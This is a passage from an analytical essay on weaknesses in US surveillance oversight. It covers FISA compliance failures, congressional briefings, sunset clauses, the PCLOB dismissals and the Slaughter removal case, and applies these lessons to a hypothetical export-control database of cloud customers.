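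The count then rose by 34 percent in 2025. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, called this a slight increase, which is fair only compared with the earlier figures. Goitein also noted that the Justice Department's inspector general thinks it is much too soon to say the pattern of violations has ended.

### Why the rules keep failing

Berman argues that such violations are inevitable under the present rules. Berman distinguishes what the Constitution requires from the rules judges use to enforce it. Some of these rules predictably let violations through because nobody can apply them accurately. Berman calls this underenforcement and gives three conditions that make it likely, all of which apply to surveillance.

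The pressure to break the rules comes partly from the work itself. Intelligence officers are responsible for preventing attacks, so they will naturally value security above other aims, and secrecy removes most of the public criticism that might push them the other way. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA after the September 11 attacks, liked to talk about getting "chalk dust" on the agency's cleats, meaning that it should go right up to the limit of what was allowed. An agency that works this close to the limit will sometimes cross it by accident.

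Violations are also hard to detect. The agency may not understand its own system, as in 2009. If it doesn't know about a breach, Berman writes, Congress and the court won't know either. This matters more when the court approves a whole program, because the judges assess all its rules in combination. If the agency describes one part wrongly, as it did with upstream collection, the judges may approve a program they would otherwise have changed.

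The last condition is a lack of clear rules and real consequences. The court has usually responded to violations by requiring more training, paperwork and reporting, and has rarely made an agency stop.

Berman's model for a better rule is *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 Supreme Court case on police questioning. The Constitution forbids prosecutors to use forced confessions, but judges often cannot tell afterwards whether a confession was forced. The Court therefore barred prosecutors from using a suspect's answers to questioning in custody as part of their main case unless the police had first given certain warnings. This rule excludes some voluntary confessions, but it is much easier to check whether the police gave the warnings than whether they forced a confession.

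Surveillance law could leave a similar margin for error. For each of its almost 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, the NSA had to judge whether the person was a foreigner abroad. If it got 99.9 percent of these decisions right, it would still have misjudged almost 350 people. Berman argues that the standard should be stricter than the Constitution requires, so that an ordinary mistake does not immediately violate someone's rights.

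This account convincingly explains why honest people keep breaking the rules, but a stricter rule only partly solves the problem of detection. An auditor can easily find searches with no written reason if the system records every search, but would have missed the FBI's untracked searches. In 2008 the NSA's rule was already fairly clear, yet 31 analysts broke it because the software did not show them which records they were searching.

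### Does discovery show that oversight works?

Defenders of the system can point out that the government did not simply hide its mistakes. In all three cases, government lawyers told the court about the problem even though it was embarrassing. The court then imposed conditions, and the agencies changed their systems. When ODNI published the 2022 opinion on the FBI, it stressed that the reported incidents predated the bureau's corrective measures. Its later release quoted the court's finding that compliance had improved.

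This reply deserves some weight. The NSA had no obvious way to benefit from admitting that its reports had been wrong, and no outsider could have discovered the alert list in 2009. The Justice Department's lawyers also had some independence from the NSA, and their question about the list exposed an error that had gone uncorrected through more than two years of reports to the court.

But reported breaches cannot show what share of all breaches the government finds. The NSA's 2009 review is the best evidence on this, because it began after the agency knew that something was wrong. The agency then found the second unlawful tool within about five weeks, although the tool had been running for almost three years. It had apparently missed the tool because nobody had looked carefully. Other programs may have similar problems that nobody has looked for.

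The delays also matter. If the NSA wrongly searches phone records using an alert list for a few days, it can correct the mistake before it does much harm. After more than two and a half years, however, the NSA had sent the FBI reports based on the records, and nobody can easily undo the investigations that followed. Correcting the mistake that late mostly protects people whose records the agency will search in the future.

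### Misuse of a cloud-customer database

License applications already give BIS the names of some remote users of advanced chips. Suppose BIS put those names and what it learns from investigations of data centers into one searchable database. Its staff would be allowed to search the database only to enforce export controls.

A BIS employee might look up the Singapore startup from the earlier example because a friend works for a competitor. The search would show roughly how much computing power the startup plans to rent, and perhaps when. Neither the startup nor its data center in Malaysia would notice. BIS might find the search if it kept good access logs and somebody reviewed them, but a search for a Chinese-linked company would look like ordinary work.

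BIS could also break the rules without any employee running a search. Its computers might automatically compare each new customer with a list of companies that interest its analysts, including some with no known connection to an export violation. This would be almost exactly what the NSA did with its alert list. If BIS published a count of its employees' searches, the count might not include these automatic comparisons.

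Other breaches could happen after the data leaves BIS. Another agency might receive a customer list for an export investigation, keep a copy, and use it two years later to prepare for trade talks or check visa applications. BIS might never learn of this, and a customer whose visa application failed would have no reason to connect the refusal to a data center's customer list.

Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing if BIS collected too much. A data center knows which names it has handed over, so it could object if BIS asked for customers the rule didn't cover. A phone company could likewise see in 2006 that the NSA was taking all its call records, but it could not see the alert list.

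The export law's confidentiality provision does not require BIS to tell a court or the customer when its staff misuse this information. In 2009, by contrast, the Justice Department could report violations to a judge. Federal agencies must tell Congress about major data breaches, but one improper search by an employee with a valid password would probably not qualify.

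## Legislators who are briefed but cannot speak

When President Obama defended the NSA's programs in June 2013, he stressed that Congress knew about them. Some members did, but a legislator may only have been notified, meaning that officials mentioned that a program exists or that something has gone wrong with it. Being informed means understanding the program well enough to judge it, which usually takes documents, expert help and a chance to ask follow-up questions. Even an informed legislator may be unable to act, because changing a law takes the votes of colleagues who may know nothing about the program.

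In July 2003, the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the surveillance that President Bush had secretly ordered after September 11. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, and without staff or lawyers to consult he could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it. The administration could still truthfully say that it had notified him. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the program.

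### Limits on the committees

In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the party leaders in each chamber and the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration kept its surveillance briefings to a similarly small group, although the program collected intelligence and was not a covert action. Since 2010, a president who limits notice of a covert action has had to give written reasons and a general description to the other committee members.

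Each committee has a few dozen staff members to oversee 18 intelligence organizations. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 tried to give Congress another source of information by letting certain members and staff attend the surveillance court's proceedings, under procedures that the attorney general writes. A bill on the House floor in April 2026 would have made the attorney general replace those procedures with ones that "ensure the access" Congress had intended (Congressional Record, 2026). Its drafters evidently thought the Justice Department had made attendance too difficult.

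Members who learn something alarming usually can't discuss it in public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But each chamber can punish its own members, and someone who reveals a secret may lose their committee seat and the access to later briefings that comes with it.

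The House Intelligence Committee can also vote to release classified information. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the full House decides. In early 2018 the committee's Republican majority used this procedure to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page, and President Trump approved the release. The Democrats' reply came out about three weeks later, with redactions. The inspector general's report later supported part of the Republicans' criticism, so the public did learn something true. But the procedure worked quickly because the majority and the president both wanted the memo released.

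### Did Congress approve bulk collection?

Congress's knowledge also mattered in court, where the government argued that legislators had ratified the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" by renewing Section 215 unchanged. This argument assumes that there was an interpretation to find, that legislators knew or could have known about it, and that their votes therefore expressed agreement.

The assumption that there was something to find is partly true. The surveillance court had not yet written an opinion explaining its interpretation of the law, so nobody in Congress could study its reasoning. But the administration prepared classified briefing papers before the renewals of 2010 and 2011. In the 2011 paper, which officials declassified in July 2013, the administration said that the orders covered substantially all the calls the companies handled, including local ones. A member who read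 it carefully would have understood the scale of the program.

Far fewer members of Congress had a fair chance to read the papers on the program than the government's argument suggests. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *ACLU v. Clapper*, members could read the 2010 paper only in secure rooms and for a limited time. They could not bring staff or discuss the program with them afterwards. In 2011 the Senate Intelligence Committee shared that year's paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it with anyone outside the committee. The 2010 election had brought in more than 90 new representatives, who had also missed the 2010 paper. The House then renewed Section 215 by 250 votes to 153.

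The House committee said in its defense that its chair, Mike Rogers, had invited all members to classified briefings where they could ask about the law. Justin Amash, one of the new Republicans, compared such briefings to a game of twenty questions, complaining that members who didn't know what the government was doing had to guess and might as well ask whether it had a talking bear.

The surveillance court accepted the ratification argument anyway. In an opinion reprinted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018), the judge wrote that many members had known about the program before the 2011 renewal and that "each Member had the opportunity to learn" about it. That reasonably describes the Senate, but it describes the House only if an invitation to a briefing counts as an opportunity to learn about a program that members had no reason to suspect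 existed.

The government's better reply was that courts do not normally count how many legislators have read a ruling before presuming that Congress accepted it. The Second Circuit agreed, but answered that the ruling is normally public, so people who dislike it can complain to their representatives, and if a legislator never hears of it, probably few people objected. When a ruling is secret, nobody can complain, so a legislator's ignorance of it doesn't show whether people would have objected.

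Kris (2015), in *On the Second Circuit's Section 215 Decision*, read this as a rule that Congress cannot ratify an interpretation the public doesn't know about. Kris, who later argued before the surveillance court as an amicus, thought the best case for such a rule was that ratification changes what a statute means without changing its words, so courts should allow it only when Congress's agreement is obvious. He wasn't sure the rule was right, either as policy or as law. His doubt is fair, because elected representatives sometimes have to make decisions in secret, such as those on intelligence budgets. But it is hard to call the 2011 vote a secret decision by Congress, because many House members didn't know they were deciding anything about bulk collection.

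### Warnings without details

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both Democrats on the Intelligence Committee, objected to the government's reading of Section 215 but could not tell the public what it was. On May 26, 2011, Wyden warned the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." The Senate renewed Section 215 that day, 72 to 23. In March 2012 the two senators wrote to Attorney General Eric Holder that there was a significant gap between what most Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it allowed.

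These warnings slightly strengthen the ratification argument, since any senator who heard the speech could have read the paper in the secure room. Outsiders don't know how many did. But the warnings failed to change the law. Voters could not demand an end to a program nobody would describe, and it continued unchanged for two more years.

Wyden tried a different approach at a public hearing on March 12, 2013. He asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper gave an answer that Wyden knew was false: "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

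Clapper gave two explanations for his answer after the Snowden disclosures. In a television interview in June, he said he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could. In a letter to the committee's chair, dated June 21 and released on July 2, he called the answer "clearly erroneous" and apologized, Roll Call (2013) reported. According to Kelly's *James Clapper Says He Forgot About the Patriot Act*, he wrote that he hadn't thought of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that he chose his words to protect the program and the second that he wasn't thinking about it.

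Clapper also wrote that his staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but that he could not correct it publicly until the program was no longer secret. For almost three months, people on both sides knew that the public record was wrong and did not correct it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* pointed out that the whole committee already knew the true answer, so Clapper had misled the public, not the senators. It blamed the committee for leaving the answer uncorrected. The committee could have announced, without giving details, that the hearing record contained errors and should not be relied on.

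That would have been better than silence, but reporters would soon have worked out which answer the committee meant and that the true answer was yes. Wyden could not issue a correction for the committee by himself, so most of the blame belongs to its leaders and the majority that supported the program.

### Why the committees are weak

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress oversees intelligence badly because its members gain little from doing it well. A member of the Armed Services Committee can win a contract for a shipyard back home and tell voters about it. Intelligence work brings few such benefits to a district, few organized interest groups support it, and members can't campaign on what they achieve.

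According to Zegart, these incentives also keep the committees short of expertise. Few members arrive knowing much about intelligence, and it takes years to learn which questions to ask. Congress made this worse by limiting how long members could serve on the committees, though the Senate abolished its eight-year limit in 2004. The committees also have less power over money than they appear to, because separate appropriations committees decide how much the agencies get.

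A 1984 theory by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explains why secrecy does so much damage to oversight. Congress can inspect agencies regularly, which they called police patrols, or wait for citizens and companies to complain, which they called fire alarms. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take less effort and members get credit for responding. But people can't complain about surveillance they haven't noticed, so the committees have to rely on police patrols, which require the time and expertise that Zegart found lacking.

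Wyden's career suggests that legislators can build up the expertise. He joined the committee in 2001 and would have had to leave long before 2013 if the eight-year limit had stayed in place. He has also made surveillance a political cause, which one would not expect from Zegart's account. But one senator's career hardly refutes that account, and he mostly lost his fights over surveillance during those 12 years.

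Defenders of the committees say that outsiders see mostly the failures, because an agency that changes course after a hard briefing leaves no public trace. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' internet records, which ended in 2011, is at least one good example. Wyden and Udall disclosed in July 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that the program was useful, that officials could not supply it, and that the program then ended. The government said it had stopped for "operational and resource reasons." Both accounts may be true, since a program with few results is an obvious one to cut. Without Snowden's leak, outsiders would not have known what the senators had done.

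The committees can also give binding instructions in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* describes a classified schedule of spending for 2026 that "has the status of law," along with a classified account of what the committees want from the agencies. Critics who judge the committees only by public hearings underestimate this power. But secrecy would also hide a committee that never used it, so the existence of the power doesn't show how often quiet briefings work.

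### What happened when Section 702 expired

A sunset is a date on which a legal power ends unless Congress renews it. It is supposed to help legislators who can't argue their case in public, because officials have to come back and ask for votes, and members can demand information or changes in return. Section 215 always had a sunset, but when it came up for renewal in 2011, members got neither information nor changes.

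In 2015, Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215 after the Second Circuit published a ruling against it on May 7. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* noted. Legislators cited the ruling hundreds of times, and Senator Rand Paul read large parts of it on the floor, according to a court filing quoted by emptywheel (2015). The ruling itself put pressure on Congress, so the comparison with 2011 is imperfect, but public knowledge probably explains much of the difference.

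In 2026, Section 702 was public knowledge, but most legislators could not discuss a secret court opinion from March. When the program was about to expire at the end of April, the Senate majority leader asked for unanimous consent to take up a short extension (Congressional Record, 2026). A single objection could have delayed it past the deadline. Wyden reserved the right to object, then read into the record the committee leaders' letter asking the administration to release the opinion. The extension to June 12 became law. The deadline had given Wyden enough leverage to get the committee leaders to make the request, but not to get an answer from the administration.

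The House had passed a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and many Democrats who supported the program refused to extend it under him. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans against and seven Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). EPIC (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

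A few days before the deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing the program would "significantly impair U.S. security." The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program, according to Michigan Public (2026). Yet by mid-July, legislators didn't "appear to be in any rush" to bring it back, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

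Collection continued after the June deadline because the surveillance court's March approval remained in force for another 278 days. The Congressional Research Service explained in June that, under the law's transition clause, the court can still hold companies in contempt if they refuse to cooperate, and that companies that cooperate keep their protection from lawsuits.

Even the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee seemed unsure of this. On the day of the vote, its chair, Rick Crawford, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Jim Himes, its top Democrat, said a court had never tested whether the program could continue. But the transition clause expressly preserves the protection. And in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, the surveillance court held that it could still enforce directives issued before then. That law's wording was slightly different,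 so a company could contest the point again, but the Brennan Center was probably right that it would be "flouting settled law."

The real deadline is March 17, 2027. After that, the Congressional Research Service wrote, the government would generally need a court order for each target. To replace the program completely, the court would have to handle more than 500 times as many individual targets as in 2025, which it obviously won't do. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A president who issued such an order would be claiming much the same power that Bush used after 2001, and a sunset gives Congress little leverage over an executive that thinks it can continue without the law.

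The delay also changed who would decide. Democrats won both chambers in November. Himes, who is in line to chair the committee, told The Hill that a renewal passed early next year would be "a very different 702." Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes therefore wanted Congress to finish before the new members arrive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

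Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, and no renewal appears to have passed since. In November the administration's top intelligence and law enforcement officials warned Congress that delay would endanger lives. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the program to the defense bill without proper debate and a vote. Their objection is strong, because members who wanted to insist on a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense budget.

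The nine extra months made it harder for the program's supporters to frighten Congress into a quick renewal, and they let collection continue while members argued. They also let the administration withhold the March opinion without losing any collection. A deadline also gives leverage to anyone with votes, even for unrelated demands. In June, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

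### Which legislators could see the cloud files

Sunset clauses have constrained export controls even less. The main export law expired in August 2001, but presidents kept the regulations in force for most of the next 17 years under emergency powers, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The new law has no general expiry date, so BIS does not have to return to Congress to keep its powers over data centers.

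Export controls fall mainly under the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, whose leaders can request individual companies' files. The intelligence committees would be more likely to see cloud customers' names if an intelligence agency obtained the names and used them in its work. The names could then end up in a classified briefing, subject to all the limits that Rockefeller complained about.

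BIS files are usually confidential business records rather than classified ones, so committee staff could help read them without the clearances that intelligence work requires. They are also easier to publish in one respect, because the export law's confidentiality provision doesn't give the president five days to object after the full committee decides to release them. Members could freely discuss the published rules, and probably also totals that reveal nothing about a particular company.

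Zegart's argument about incentives also gives some reason for hope, because chip makers and cloud companies have lobbyists and employ voters. But these companies mostly want licenses and care less about what BIS does with their customers' names, and the Singapore startup has no senator to represent it. If the top Democrat on the Banking Committee read the startup's file and saw that BIS had confused an investor with someone else, the senator could press BIS to fix the mistake, but could not tell the startup what the file contained unless the full committee agreed.

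## Watchdogs that can be emptied or dismissed

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) explained the phone-records program to the public in detail, which Senator Wyden had been unable to do, and a majority of its members called for ending the program. In 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's four members.

A watchdog's independence has four parts: access to an agency's files and staff, freedom to publish findings so that outsiders can check them, power to make the agency change something when the watchdog objects, and security of office, so that members don't lose their jobs over an unwelcome conclusion. A watchdog can be strong in some of these and very weak in others. The surveillance court can refuse an application but depends on the government for its facts, while the intelligence committees can see a great deal but publish little of it.

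### What the board can see, publish and change

The first version of the PCLOB had little freedom to publish. Congress put it inside the president's office in 2004, and its members served "at the pleasure of the President." In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Lanny Davis, a board member, resigned in response and told Congress that independent oversight was not possible while the White House treated the board as part of its staff.

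Congress rebuilt the board that August. The new law requires the board to report at least twice a year, include minority views in its reports, and publish as much as classification allows. Agencies still check the text for secrets, so they keep some influence over what the public reads.

The board has good access to information but relies on cooperation. Agencies must give it relevant records, including classified ones, but Congress twice declined to give it subpoena power. To get documents from a phone company, a majority of the board's members can ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. An attorney general who refuses must explain why in writing and notify the Judiciary committees. In 2015 Congress also denied the board any information that an agency considers related to covert action. The board's reliance on cooperation mattered little in 2013, when President Obama supported its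 review, but a less willing administration could make it wait.

The board cannot compel change, so its influence depends on readers who can. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit agreed with the board that the law had not authorized the phone-records program. In 2019 the same court took much of its description of Section 702 from a board report, because many of the official procedures were still secret.

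### Years without members

The rebuilt board had no members for more than four years after the old members' terms ended in January 2008. The Senate never voted on President Bush's nominees, and President Obama nominated only two people before December 2011. Four part-time members took office in August 2012, enough for a quorum, but only a chair could hire staff. The Senate did not confirm a chair until May 2013, when it voted 53 to 45.

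The board was idle even though nobody had dismissed its members. In those years the NSA admitted its errors with the alert list and upstream collection, and Congress twice renewed Section 215, all without advice from the board Congress had created to review such programs.

The problem came back in early 2017, when departures left the board without a quorum until October 2018. Congress made a small fix in 2018 by letting the remaining members hire staff by unanimous vote when there is no chair.

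### Did the phone records help?

The board published its study of the phone-records program on January 23, 2014, less than eight months after its chair took office. Its members received secret briefings and also held a public workshop and a public hearing, where officials, a former surveillance court judge and critics of the program spoke.

They also tested the government's claim that the program worked. The agencies had listed 54 terrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had helped, and 12 of them involved the phone records. The board asked what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have learned another way. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego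 taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The driver had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Officials valued the records partly because they could quickly show that a foreign plot had no American connection. The majority accepted that this had some value but did not think it justified collecting nearly everyone's records.

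Three members, David Medine, Patricia Wald and James Dempsey, concluded that the program was unlawful and should end. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed on both points. They considered the government's reading of the law reasonable and the majority's test of the program's usefulness too narrow.

All five board members did agree on some immediate limits. One was to search two steps from a seed number instead of three, which removes by far the largest group of numbers. President Obama had already announced this change on January 17, after hearing from the board in private.

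The USA Freedom Act of 2015 adopted many of the board's other recommendations, including the end of bulk collection, the amicus panel and the duty to publish significant court opinions. Phone companies kept the records, and the government needed the surveillance court's approval for each search term.

The board deserves only part of the credit, because a panel Obama appointed had recommended similar changes in December 2013, and the Second Circuit's ruling also put pressure on Congress. But the board had publicly examined, case by case, whether the program worked, which neither the surveillance court nor the intelligence committees had done. The board later found that the NSA's smaller replacement program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

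### Two reports on Section 702

The board judged Section 702 much more favorably than the phone-records program. In July 2014 all five members found that Congress had authorized the core of the program and that it was valuable. It had supplied the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot in about 30 cases. Robertson wrote in *PRISM is legal, says panel that bashed NSA phone spying* that civil liberties groups weren't happy with the report. But the same five people had looked for results in both programs and found them only in Section 702, which suggests that the board was following the evidence.

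The members thought that some features, including the searches for Americans, brought Section 702 close to the constitutional limit. Medine and Wald wanted the surveillance court to approve search terms that identified Americans, but the other three did not go that far.

By September 2023 the board's five members had all changed since 2014, and there was much more evidence of improper FBI searches. Like their predecessors, the new members all thought the program was valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. But Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc wanted the court to approve nearly all searches for Americans before officials could read the results, so the minority view of 2014 became the board's main recommendation. Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno objected that this would make the searches too slow to be useful, including those that help the FBI warn Americans targeted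 by foreign hackers. In April 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

The board split 3–2 twice, over the phone records and over these searches, and Democrats were the majority both times. The statute requires presidents to choose members without regard to party, but anyone who wanted a different conclusion could see which members to replace.

### The dismissals of January 2025

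On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them to resign by January 23. On January 27, LeBlanc and Felten learned by email that the White House considered their positions to have ended on January 23. The emails gave no reason. Trump had nominated both of them in his first term. Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during that term, stayed on the board.

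The board needs three members for a quorum. Without the dismissals, Franklin's extended term would still have ended on January 29, 2025, leaving exactly three. Felten could have stayed until January 29, 2026, at the latest, so the board would have lost its quorum by then unless the Senate had confirmed someone new.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that the board cannot carry out many of its statutory tasks without a quorum. In the lawsuit that followed the dismissals, the government argued that the board could still work on projects it had opened while it had a quorum, and could issue reports by staff and individual members. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board had adopted rules for working without one.

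LeBlanc and Felten had warned that without them the board was very unlikely to finish its next report on Section 702 before Congress had to decide on renewal in April 2026. The staff did finish one, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on April 2, with Williams as the only board member listed.

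The staff concluded that the 2024 reforms were having their intended effect and that the agencies followed the rules for choosing targets more than 99.8 percent of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the report comprehensive and said it made a strong case for renewal. Wyden told Nextgov/FCW that Williams had "put out a report that says Trump needs to do more warrantless spying" (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

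Wyden's criticism is hasty, because the FBI had changed its searches a great deal since 2023 and a full board might also have reached a milder conclusion than before. But in 2014 and 2023 readers could compare the majority's reasoning with the dissents. In 2026 the only remaining member had dissented from the board's main recommendation three years earlier, and nobody else was left to write an opposing opinion.

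### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in February 2025. The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-records searches in 2009 while serving on the surveillance court. On May 21 he ruled that the dismissals were unlawful.

The board's statute does not say that a president needs a reason to dismiss a member. Judge Walton inferred a limit because Congress, when it rebuilt the board in 2007, deleted the words about serving at the president's pleasure and added six-year terms. He wrote that an unlimited power of dismissal would make members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

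The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his order six weeks later. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three of its judges explained that Congress must use very clear language to restrict a president's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases much as a court does, and the PCLOB only analyzes and advises. The judges did not think the loss of a quorum changed the result. On July 18 the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider.

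The Justice Department argued in August that it was "particularly implausible" that Congress had restricted the removal of PCLOB members in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief on the other side, which a lawyer from Wyden's office helped write. However, legislators' views in 2025 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2007.

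Walton was probably right that Congress wanted an independent board. But the government has the better argument about the text, because Congress had expressly protected dozens of other officials from dismissal.

In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. The hold lasted most of a year.

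### *Trump v. Slaughter*

That case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. The law allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners.

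The majority started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single president. It reasoned that if officials use that power on the president's behalf, the president must be able to dismiss them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices also relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789. The underlying democratic argument is that voters can vote out a president whose agencies behave badly but not a commissioner, so a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss is hardly accountable to them.

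The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the majority's reasoning did not apply to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from removal in a separate decision that day.

The case for independence is stronger for a watchdog than for the FTC. A president who cannot dismiss an FTC commissioner may be unable to carry out a policy on mergers, but he can still run a surveillance program exactly as before if a PCLOB member criticizes it. Supporters of removal can answer that board members read some of the government's most closely guarded secrets, and that a president should be able to dismiss someone he no longer trusts with them. That is a good reason to allow dismissal for mishandling secrets, but a weak reason to allow it without explanation.

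*Slaughter* also doesn't clearly settle the PCLOB case. The majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, but the PCLOB issues no rules, brings no lawsuits and fines nobody. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes the court's remark that not every office Congress creates "necessarily" comes with executive power. The White House defended the PCLOB dismissals by citing the president's power to remove people "who exercise his executive authority," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but it is disputed whether board members exercise that authority.

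The board's lack of power may be its members' best constitutional defense. If Congress let the board block surveillance orders, the board would look much more like the FTC, and the president would have a stronger claim to control it. But LeBlanc and Felten also have to persuade the judges that the statute protects them, and *Slaughter* doesn't help them do that.

*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), published by the Brennan Center on November 13, 2026, urged the D.C. Circuit to rule for the removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered removals from "two obscure government boards," one of which appears to be the PCLOB.

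The panel does not seem to have ruled yet, so the July 2025 suspension remains in force and LeBlanc and Felten remain off the board. An appeal to the Supreme Court might not help them. In October the justices refused to hear a dismissed labor board member's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*, although that refusal does not settle the legal question.

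### Three other kinds of watchdog

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they review, and they report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can demand their agency's records and subpoena documents from companies. The Justice Department's inspector general needed that access to find the omissions in the Carter Page applications. But a president can dismiss inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 without doing either. That September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

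The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the comptroller general cannot exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. The GAO can therefore investigate and publish but cannot give agencies orders. It can sue many agencies for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

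According to Gibson Dunn, the Supreme Court left open whether presidents can dismiss the heads of such legislative agencies at will. The administration is already testing a similar limit. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* describes its effort to remove the head of the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. The GAO is better protected because its statute specifies who may remove the comptroller general.

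Britain's watchdog can block interception warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant normally needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies afterwards. It must tell people about any serious error it finds that has significantly harmed them, if doing so is in the public interest.

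The prime minister appoints the commissioners for renewable three-year terms but generally cannot remove one unless both houses of Parliament agree. The short terms are a weakness because commissioners who want another need the prime minister to reappoint them. The prime minister can also leave sensitive passages out of the published annual report. Like the American surveillance court, the commissioners usually hear only from the government when they consider a warrant. That court's judges have life tenure, which protects them better than any commissioner, but they still kept renewing the phone-records program.

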